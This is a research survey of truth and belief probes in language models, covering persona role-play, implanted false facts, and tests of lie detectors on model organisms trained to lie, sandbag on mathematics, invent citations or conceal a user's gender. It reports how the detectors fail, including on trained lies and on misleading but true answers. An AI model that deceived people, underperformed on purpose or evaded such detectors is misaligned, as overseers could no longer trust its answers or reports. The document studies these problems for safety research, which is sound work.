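In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how a probe's output for a claim changes with the sentences before it. One of their datasets uses school science questions, such as when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The prompt first presents premises as correct, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and then presents an answer as correct. In other versions, the researchers called the premises incorrect, replaced them with unrelated sentences or random characters, or left them out.

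The table gives average outputs for two logistic-regression probes on Llama-2-7B. One learned from answers without premises and the other from answers with them.

| Premises and answer | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Premises called correct, right answer | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Premises called incorrect, right answer | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| No premises | 0.50 | 0.50 |
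| Premises called incorrect, wrong answer | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Premises called correct, wrong answer | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Premises changed the output even of the probe trained without them. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was accurate but unaffected by the premises. Such a layer would have suggested that the probe read a belief the model holds regardless of context.

Whether a shift like this is reasonable depends on what the probe is supposed to read. Suppose a text states that the Earth stands still and then that the Sun orbits the Earth. If the probe reads what follows from the text, its output for the second claim should rise a lot. If it reads the model's credence, the output should rise only as far as the first statement is good evidence. Say the model starts with a credence of 0.01 that the Earth stands still, and that texts of this kind say so 90% of the time if it is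 true and 10% of the time if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the new credence is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.08

The credence that the Sun orbits the Earth should then also rise to about 0.08. An output of 0.9 would be correct for a supposition but a large error for a belief.

Schouten and colleagues test for a similar difference by calling premises incorrect. A model that accepts this label should stop treating the premises as support for the answer, while one that relies on its own assessment of the premises should ignore the label. The outputs for right answers, 0.78 and 0.59, fit neither pattern exactly. The version of OLMo-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions depended more, in its later layers, on how the text labeled the premises than the pretrained version did. This suggests that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even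 when its own assessment differs.

Other shifts are errors under all four readings. An unrelated sentence about Venice or a string of random characters shouldn't change the score for a claim about the Sun. Yet for the probe trained without premises, unrelated premises moved the output 0.90 times as far as relevant ones, and random characters moved it 1.04 times as far. Training with premises reduced these figures to 0.58 and 0.52. *How Context Shapes Truth* also reports that relevant context usually changes truth representations more than random context, but it compares the two only at the final layer.

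### Fifteen historical personas

A persona is a character that a model plays because of a prompt or further training. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a persona changes what a probe reads as well as what the model writes. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures, including Herodotus, Machiavelli and Darwin, and five general types, such as a Renaissance advisor.

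For each persona, Sturgeon and colleagues generated 120 false statements that the character would have accepted and 120 false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, but they list "the Sun orbits the Earth" among the statements he would have rejected. That claim would belong in the accepted group for Machiavelli, who was alive in 1500. Since all the statements are false by present-day knowledge, the two groups differ only in whether the character would have accepted them.

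They induced the personas in four ways. The lightest was a prompt describing the character. Another put up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context without naming the character. A third, persona fine-tuning, trained the model on 300 answers written in character. The most extensive, character training, started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trained the model on the character's descriptions of itself.

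For comparison, the researchers also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. After they trained Llama on bad medical advice, 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned.

They fitted logistic-regression probes on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data, then rescaled each score:

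rescaled score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

After rescaling, an average false statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. The lift is how much a false claim's rescaled score rises after training.

Alongside the probes, the researchers ran two behavioural tests. In both, they first made the model assert a false claim. In one test, they then replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For example, if the claim was that the Sun orbits the Earth, they might ask whether nearby stars should appear to shift over a year, which they do because the Earth moves. These are the results for Llama.

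| Training | Lift | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes what a model writes but has little effect on what it represents as true. The models did adopt their personas. When asked about its identity, the prompted model answered in character every time, and the fine-tuned model did so 98.4% of the time.

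The three lifts measure different things, so their order is more informative than the ratios between them. The first two are for falsehoods the historical characters accepted, while +0.28 is the average for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. On neutral facts, emergent misalignment produced a lift of only about +0.01. The paper also gives +0.124 as the difference between accepted and rejected falsehoods at layer 30 of 80, and that difference is +0.201 at layer 56.

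The order was the same on Qwen, with lifts of +0.04, +0.089 and +0.15. A control compared one persona, Ada Lovelace, with emergent misalignment after equal amounts of training. With about 7,000 examples on Llama, the lift was +0.17 for the persona and +0.44 for emergent misalignment. With 4,000 examples on Qwen, both lifts were near zero, and the persona's was slightly larger.

Persona fine-tuning left some commitment to the character's views. The persona models defended 14.2% of the falsehoods their characters would have accepted, but only 0.5% of those their characters would have rejected. When challenged about the aether, the model playing Darwin withdrew the claim in character, saying that he was no physicist. This withdrawal may partly be good acting, since the prompt described Darwin as modest and ready to admit uncertainty. But modesty can't explain the overall pattern, because the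 models defended 64.9% of the true statements their characters would have accepted.

The behavioural tests support the probe readings better for personas than for emergent misalignment. After persona fine-tuning, the model defended about 7% of claims with probe scores one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The emergently misaligned model defended false claims at high rates in every category, including neutral facts whose scores had barely changed. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as a general reluctance to give up its earlier claims. Its high defence rate is therefore weak evidence that the probe had detected new beliefs.

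Character training also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. A probe retrained on the character-trained model gave lower scores to truths that the character's era rejected than to truths it accepted. The original probe did not show this difference, because the direction separating true from false statements had rotated during training.

### Why the protection gap can be large

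One set of figures seems to contradict the claim that role-play is shallow. Sturgeon and colleagues define a "protection gap":

gap = change for accepted falsehoods − change for rejected falsehoods

At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was +0.86 for prompting and +0.93 for persona fine-tuning, far larger than any of the lifts. It was positive for all 15 personas under both methods.

The gap can be positive even when the probe scores both accepted and rejected falsehoods as less true than before. At layer 30, the persona prompt lowered the average score of accepted falsehoods by 0.91 and of rejected ones by 1.88, which gives a gap of +0.97. At layer 56, accepted falsehoods still scored close to rejected ones after persona induction.

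The gaps are also measured in raw probe scores, while the lifts are on a scale where 0 is false and 1 is true. After character training, the gap at layer 56 was +0.56 in raw scores but only about +0.04 on the rescaled version of the original probe. The large raw gaps could therefore reflect a small movement toward "true".

But a prompt changes more than the wording of the output. On the probe, true statements that the character would have accepted fell by 1.61 at layer 30, so accepted falsehoods moved 0.70 closer to them. If chat formatting alone caused the general fall, the persona caused this relative movement. That is hard to judge at layer 30, because Sturgeon and colleagues found that their probe ranked ordinary statements in chat format no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 of Llama, though it reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56.

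Some of the gap also comes from having any character's biography in the context. At layer 30, the gap was +0.88 with 32 biographical facts about the right character, +0.67 with facts about other characters, and +0.33 with neutral encyclopedia facts. On Qwen, however, only the matching biographies gave a positive gap.

The same data provide some evidence on whether the probe tracks what most people say. Without a persona, accepted falsehoods had an average raw score of −1.10, slightly below the −0.97 of rejected ones, while period truths averaged +0.41. A claim's past popularity evidently did not raise its score, but the probe could still be tracking what most people say now.

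The researchers also trained a probe to distinguish accepted from rejected falsehoods. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's. So Llama represented which falsehoods suited the character, mostly along a different direction from the truth probe's.

### When the answer bypasses the probe

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, gave Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models the persona of a European scholar in 1500. The models called 41% to 89% of the period's falsehoods true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probes' readings shifted in the same direction.

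Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the models' hidden states to test whether the answers depended on them. This reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If a persona raised the share of falsehoods that a model calls true from 5% to 65%, cutting that 60-point increase by 13% would still leave the share at about 57%.

A probe on the hidden state where the model generates its answer gave a similar result. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. A probe can therefore predict a persona's answers well from a direction that contributes little to them. Ghosh found much the same when models wrote full sentences and when fine-tuning induced the persona.

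The conclusions of Ghosh and of Sturgeon and colleagues sound opposed, but they measured different things.

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Ghosh |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B | Four model families |
| Personas | 15 characters and types | A scholar in 1500 |
| Token position | End of the statement | Also the position of the generated answer |
| Main measures | Change in the average probe score; behaviour when challenged | Falsehoods called true; effect left after removing directions |

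Both studies found that personas strongly change a model's answers and that probe readings shift in the persona's favour. They differ mainly on how much the readings shift. That difference could come from how the shift is measured, because a small change in the average can move many claims across a cut-off. After persona fine-tuning, the accepted falsehoods in Llama averaged 0.43 on the rescaled measure, just below the midpoint. The difference could also come from where the probe is applied, because a position closer to the answer should carry more information about what the model is about to write.

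The removal test creates a more serious problem for the claim that role-play is shallow. If a persona's answers mostly bypass the truth direction, a small change along that direction is weak evidence that the model still regards the falsehood as false. The persona could have changed another representation that influences the answer more. The low rate of defence after persona fine-tuning is better evidence for shallowness because it doesn't depend on a probe.

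Ghosh's test is also limited because it removed only linear directions, and a model could store the same information in more than one place, so removing one copy might change little. Ghosh is also less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. Schouten and colleagues found some causal influence in a different test, on Llama-2-13B. When they moved the hidden states of a true premise toward "false", the probe's output for a claim that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. This shows that the direction affects later probe readings, but not that it affects the model's answers.

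A probe may also work less well when a model adopts a persona other than the standard assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* gives this warning after finding that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends on the persona. Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their probes after fine-tuning and found that ordinary persona training had barely changed the direction (cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the original). For prompted personas, they used only the original probe, so they could have missed part of the change.

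### Facts implanted by fine-tuning

Playing a scholar from 1500 is different from learning that the Sun orbits the Earth. A model that had learned this should also say so as an ordinary assistant and use it when reasoning about the planets. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures how deeply models hold facts implanted by fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues, who adapted their behavioural tests from that paper, report that it found some implanted facts behave much like genuine knowledge, but those that contradict basic knowledge of the world remain brittle. A belief that the Sun orbits the Earth would presumably be brittle, because so much else that a model has learned depends on the Earth orbiting the Sun.

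A higher probe score for an implanted claim may not show whether training changed only the intended beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* trained models on false claims and used truth probes to track both related beliefs and unrelated ones that should have stayed the same. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but some unrelated ones shifted too. In the 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but the change did not always spread strongly to related ones. A higher score could therefore mean that training disturbed the model's beliefs more generally, or that it added an isolated fact the model doesn't connect to anything else.

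### Following a probe through a conversation

A user can also change the context by disagreeing. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then kept the probe's weights fixed as the conversation continued. The user asked again, agreed, proposed a wrong answer or gave the right one. In further tests, the user only said the answer seemed wrong.

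Models rarely corrected an error unless the user supplied an answer. If a model had said that the Sun orbits the Earth, replying "I think that's wrong" would rarely lead it to the right answer, but telling it that the Earth orbits the Sun usually would. Tran studied 81 errors that persisted when Qwen2.5-7B was asked the same question a second time. Repeating the question through the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing.

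The fixed probe's score rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, but it also rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions where the model kept a wrong answer. Tran argues that a measure of truth would rise only when the answer became correct, and calls the score a "persistence readout" instead.

This is good evidence against reading the score as truth, but weaker evidence against reading it as the model's belief. If the model repeats an error in a new chat, it plausibly holds that error across contexts, and a probe of its beliefs could reasonably give the error a high score. The score also fell when Qwen abandoned a right answer for the user's wrong one, though it should have risen if the probe simply followed the latest speaker. However, the user's request for a brief answer may have changed the form of the second reply, and that alone could have raised some scores.

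The pattern also depends on the model. It held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B, and the results for Llama-3-8B supported it after Tran trimmed that model's answers, but it did not hold on new questions for the other four models. Tran did not alter any hidden states, so the result shows only what the score correlates with, not whether it influences the answer.

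## Tests on models whose beliefs are known in advance

Tran's scores were hard to interpret because nobody knew whether Qwen believed the answers it kept repeating. Every test of a belief probe has this problem. To score the probe, researchers need to know what the model believes, and they can't infer this from its answers, because the probe is meant for cases where those answers are unreliable. They can try to avoid this problem by prompting or training a model to say things that it very probably knows are false.

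### Why a false statement may not be a lie

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They give several reasons why a model might say something false without lying.

A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have no plan to mislead them. It may only have learned to link the name with a kind of answer, much as a stick insect's body fools predators without the insect planning to. Researchers can test for a plan by changing what the user seems to know and checking whether the model adapts, but this takes a lot of work for each example.

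The model might also be playing a part. MASK, a widely used honesty test, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the documents were secure, but it wrote the reply like a scene in a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most likely written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may not have been lying, just as a novelist isn't lying when they write a false line for a character.

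Finally, the prompt might have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, whereas telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always worked after MASK prompts. If Gemini really came to believe that it was Qwen, its statement "I am Qwen" was false but sincere, and an accurate belief probe should score it as true. A researcher who had labelled the statement a lie would count the probe's correct reading as an error.

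Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can settle whether an answer is deceptive if the model states an intention to deceive. But labels based on written reasoning count a deceptive answer as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intention. Researchers can instead fine-tune a belief into a model, but they must still check that the model holds it.

### Alice, Bob and the "quirky" models

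In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to control what a model knows. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. Bob's errors followed simple rules. He accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so he called 37 + 15 = 62 true. He called a product review positive if it contained any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. They fine-tuned eight base models, of up to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

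Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. In Alice's prompts the right answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either one. In Bob's prompts they come apart. The researchers measured how far a probe stayed with the truth:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. In arithmetic, for example, harder questions had larger numbers. The floor in this test averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

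| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
| Difference of means with covariance correction | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| Top principal component of contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

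Contrast pairs helped the labelled probes, but the two methods that learn a direction without labels came last. Their expected advantage is that they can also train on hard questions and on Bob's prompts, where nobody has trustworthy labels. When Mallen and colleagues gave them all of this data, the share recovered fell to 15% for CCS and 36% for the principal component. CCS was also sensitive to wording. On Mistral-7B, using a mixture of prompt styles instead of one cut its share from 67% to about zero, while logistic regression's share rose from 63% to 70%. However, both unsupervised methods rarely switched to tracking Bob's answers, and a probe that did well on Alice's easy questions usually did well on Bob's hard ones.

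The choice of layer mattered too. Probes on middle layers mostly still tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on Alice's prompts, a rule that needs no labels from Bob's prompts.

The results are good evidence that a model can keep information about the right answer in a readable form while it outputs something else. They are weaker evidence about lying, because several of the prompts ask, for example, "Does Bob think that" a certain city is a capital, and a model that has learned Bob's habits answers honestly when it gives Bob's wrong view. Mallen and colleagues also point out that a model might never use the truth to choose its answers, and that its answers might differ from the truth only on questions that people can't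 check. A probe trained on easy questions would then have no examples in which the model's answers differ from the truth.

### Checking that a model organism is lying

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known trait so that they can test detectors on it. In a study that the UK AI Security Institute published in June 2026, Cooney counts a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it is false in that context. Proving that the model believes this is a kind of lie detection, so researchers can test a detector only on lies they can expose in some other way.

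Cooney surveyed seven families of model organisms with publicly available weights and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. For three families, the developers had checked only behaviour, such as whether a model did badly on a test until it saw a password. For others, they had kept the secret out of the training data, but the model could still have learned a pattern of responses without representing the secret. The strongest evidence was for models trained to act as if the user had a particular gender while denying that they knew it. But one of these models, trained to treat users as female, assumed they were male 23% of the time on Cooney's new questions.

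The base model may be part of the problem, because a model isn't lying when it denies a trait it doesn't believe it has. Researchers built many of the earlier organisms on Llama 3.3 70B, which is poor at describing itself. Without any special training, it said it had hidden traits, such as inventing citations, in answer to 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

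Cooney therefore trained 13 new organisms on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that write out their reasoning. In some, the secret was the user's gender. Others deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English, invented citations about AI safety, or promoted themselves over other AI systems. To make each one, Cooney wrote a prompt describing the secret, collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, used another model to tidy them, and then fine-tuned the original model on them without the prompt. The fine-tuned models acknowledged the secret in their reasoning but denied it in their answers.

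Cooney discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But training had taught the models to write such reasoning, so the reasoning might have been only a habit. For some organisms, Cooney added questions that did not ask about the belief but whose answers depended on it. One asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, in which the form of "went" depends on the speaker's gender. Gender models built on the older Qwen model used the intended gender in 60% of such cases, and those built on the newer one did so in 78%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions, including one disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. The other seven organisms were not tested this way, so the evidence for their beliefs is weaker.

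### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney compared these organisms with models that were merely told to lie. In that test, models answered trivia questions under one of 64 prompts that encouraged lying or 64 that encouraged honesty, and Cooney kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Four detectors then tried to tell the lies from the honest answers:

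- The Apollo probe reads hidden states across the answer. It learns from true and false statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, which is new in this study, asks the model whether it just lied and reads the hidden state at its "yes" or "no".
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes–no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and uses the output probabilities of the answers.
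- The reasoning judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's written reasoning and answer but not its instructions.

Across 31 models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models when the lying was prompted. The rank correlations with a general measure of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Part of the judge's trend comes from its low scores, 0.52 to 0.60, on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models. None of these models writes out its reasoning, so the judge had little to read.

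The detectors did much worse when the lying came from training. The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
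| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe looks useless on trained lies when judged by balanced accuracy, but its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was still 0.75. Much of the failure therefore came from the cut-off, which Cooney had set so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary conversations. Cooney also found a discrepancy in how the probe developers' code set the cut-off for a role-playing test. The developers had reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies in that test while flagging 1% of honest text. Correcting the discrepancy reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

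The drop may not be due to training alone, because the organisms also told a different kind of lie. To separate the two causes, Cooney gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a prompt, with no fine-tuning. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored about 0.5, so they fail on this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later drop.

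The reasoning judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms, by far the best result, but the test was biased in its favour. Training had taught the models to write down their secrets, and Cooney's filter removed cases where the hidden belief couldn't be verified. If a model lies 100 times and mentions the hidden belief in its reasoning in 60 of those cases, a judge that catches only those 60 detects 60% of the lies. Discarding the other 40 as unverifiable raises its detection rate to 100%. The 0.82 is therefore a fair measure of how well the judge catches lies that a model reasons about openly, but it probably overstates how well the judge would do on a model that kept its beliefs out of its reasoning.

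Cooney distinguishes a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that they add useful evidence to a wider investigation, and a probe that ranks lies above honest answers three times out of four might do that. The strong hope is that they could support a claim such as "there is at most a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal", which none of the detectors is close to doing.

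### Different lies need different probes

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, collects several kinds of lies and honest answers from open-weight models. It includes lies from models prompted to lie and from models trained to lie. Existing detectors did little better than chance in many of the benchmark's settings, and they did especially poorly when the conversation alone did not show that the model was lying.

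In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how well detectors transfer from one kind of lie to another. They trained small neural networks on cases where a model had been told to deceive about simple facts. Using hidden states from the whole depth of the model and 3,000 training examples, the networks averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new lies of the same kind but only 0.67 on other kinds. Extra training examples often made transfer slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest the networks partly detected the instruction to lie, which would not help when a model lies for another reason.

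The networks did no better than chance on one kind of lie, in which a user says that a correct answer will help them build a biological weapon and the model picks a wrong one. It isn't clear that all of these answers are lies. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then announced that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user probably wouldn't do. Cooney had another model check the answers that the dataset lists as correct, and the second model disagreed with the listed answer in 34% of the supposed lies from Llama. A response may still be a lie when the listed answer is wrong, because a model that consistently gives that answer in neutral conditions presumably believes it. But errors in the answer key make the results harder to trust.

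In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better training prompt would solve the transfer problem. They trained Apollo-style probes on Gemma-2-9B with many pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, some aimed at particular kinds of deception such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of facts in the training statements explained 2.5%.

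| Probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The gain of 0.108 in the last row is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose those probes using the test data. To check this, Natarajan and colleagues generated new examples of 16 kinds of deception. The probe designed for a given kind beat the standard probe in 12 cases. It ranked among the top three of the 16 probes in eight cases, compared with three expected by chance. So matching a probe to the kind of deception helps, but not reliably.

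For nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained on that dataset scored at least 0.993 on new examples from it. The hidden states therefore separate honest from deceptive answers, but either the direction differs between datasets or the probe fails to find a shared one, as with the kinds of truth that Ying and colleagues studied. Natarajan and colleagues did not report a probe trained on all ten datasets together, so their result is stronger evidence against a universal probe trained on simple facts than against universal probes in general.

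### Misleading without saying anything false

Smith and colleagues suggested that a detector of known falsehoods would catch every case of strategic deception, along with some harmless falsehoods such as fiction. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, disputes this with an American court case. A lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He had, but he replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. The reply was true, but it implied that he had never had one himself.

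An answer like Bronston's is misleading but contains no falsehood for a truth probe to detect. To test this, Berger wrote an honest answer, a lie and a misleading but true answer to each of 97 questions. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When asked to mislead without lying and shown two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B chose it 67 times. Mistral-7B did no better than chance.

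Berger then trained truth probes on ordinary true and false statements, presented either alone or as answers to questions, and counted how many of the 97 answers of each type the probes classified as false.

| Model | Training text | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statements alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Questions and answers | 84% | 74% | 7% |
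| Gemma-2-9B | Statements alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Questions and answers | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Statements alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | Questions and answers | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes trained on statements alone missed about half of the misleading answers, which supports Berger's point. They flagged the other half, which is stranger because those statements weren't false and the probes were given them without the questions that made them misleading. Perhaps the hand-written sentences were too unlike the training data for the probes to classify them well.

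Training probes on questions and answers raised the share of misleading answers they flagged, and Berger sees this as a way to build better deception detectors. It may be, but it makes the probe a worse measure of belief. If a model knows that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey, a belief probe should score that sentence as true whatever question came before it. The retrained probes may have learned to detect bad answers, which would cover both lies and evasions. Berger suggests a more direct approach: probing separately for what the model takes to be true and what it expects the listener to believe, and looking for outputs that would lead the listener to a false belief.

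### Finding the answer that a model won't give

A belief probe can test which of several answers a model recognises as correct without determining whether the model is deceiving anyone, as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) does. The idea comes from a technique in which police show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger reaction to the true one.

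The model reads a multiple-choice question with its options, and Dingeto saves the hidden state at the end of each option. A direction comes from questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything:

w = average of (state of the right option − average state of the wrong options)

On a new question, the option whose hidden state scores highest along w counts as the one the model recognises. Ten known questions were enough to find a good direction.

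Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers they knew were wrong. The method picked out the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time, where guessing would give about 25%. On questions that the models didn't know, it was right only 28% to 40% of the time, whereas a probe that had learned the subject from its labels would have done well on both sets. With only two options, a probe can succeed by reading the output and reversing it, because the right answer is always the opposite of the lie. One such probe scored 0.985, then fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on lies. Using more than two options rules out this shortcut.

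The method also worked on models trained to underperform. It found the right answer 85% of the time in a model that Dingeto trained, and 93% and 90% of the time in two that other researchers had built. Some of these models may be giving wrong answers by reflex rather than lying, but that matters less here because the test is whether the knowledge can still be read. After Dingeto used an unlearning method to remove knowledge from Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions whose answers the model had never known. Other researchers have found that a little retraining can restore much of what such methods remove, so a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone from the model's weights.

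The direction also had some effect on Gemma's choices. When Dingeto added it to the hidden states of a wrong option, the model chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

The method needs a list of candidate answers, so it can't recover a belief that nobody thought to ask about. Models can also be trained so that such readings fail.

Dingeto's results look much better than Cooney's on trained lying, but the tasks differ. Dingeto compared four answers to one question, which requires no cut-off, and the answers concerned facts that the models learned in ordinary training, not secrets added by fine-tuning. Dingeto also tried to tell whether a model that gave a wrong answer was hiding the right one or didn't know it, which is closer to Cooney's task. On the model that Dingeto had trained to underperform, the AUROC was 0.718, close to the 0.75 that Cooney's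 two probes reached on trained lies. A detector that used only the model's outputs reached 0.645.

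## What a decodable signal must satisfy to count as a belief

Dingeto's method could identify an answer that a model was withholding, but finding an answer in a hidden state doesn't establish that the model believes it. Some critics would reject the whole search because they think language models can't have beliefs.

### Can a text predictor have beliefs?

In 2021, Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch words together according to how they usually combine, without any model of the world. Shanahan made a related argument in 2022, comparing language models to an encyclopedia. Saying that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda is a figure of speech, because an encyclopedia stores sentences without judging them. In Shanahan's view, a language model also contains knowledge but makes no judgements, since it only models which words are likely to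 follow which.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to choose her investments. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text might do better if it tracks what is true. But it might not, and they cite evolutionary models in which accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and others in which a creature does better if it doesn't learn from its environment at all. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. They don't fully answer the objection, because a sceptic could grant that a language model tracks something like truth and still deny that this belongs to a model of the world.

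*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) responds to two broader strategies for denying that models have minds. One is to argue that if a model passes a test but fails a slightly altered version, it probably never had the ability. The paper replies that the failure can have other causes. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry" and have no direct access to its letters, which is more like a problem of perception than of reasoning. People make systematic errors too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

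The other strategy explains a model's behaviour by its causal history, which is supposed to make it unnecessary to appeal to beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues find neither strategy decisive. They think that people's ordinary readiness to attribute beliefs to chatbots is a reason to do so, though further evidence could defeat it. They also think that attributing consciousness requires much more caution. Their conclusion makes it reasonable to interpret coherent behaviour as a sign of belief by default, but it doesn't help anyone find a belief in a hidden state.

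How coherent the behaviour is can be measured. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts. Some asked how probable something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at stated odds. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1 for each case. For decisions, they assumed that

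log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z

where a and b depend on the prompt and b is positive, so a higher z always makes the action more likely. They inferred z from a model's probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

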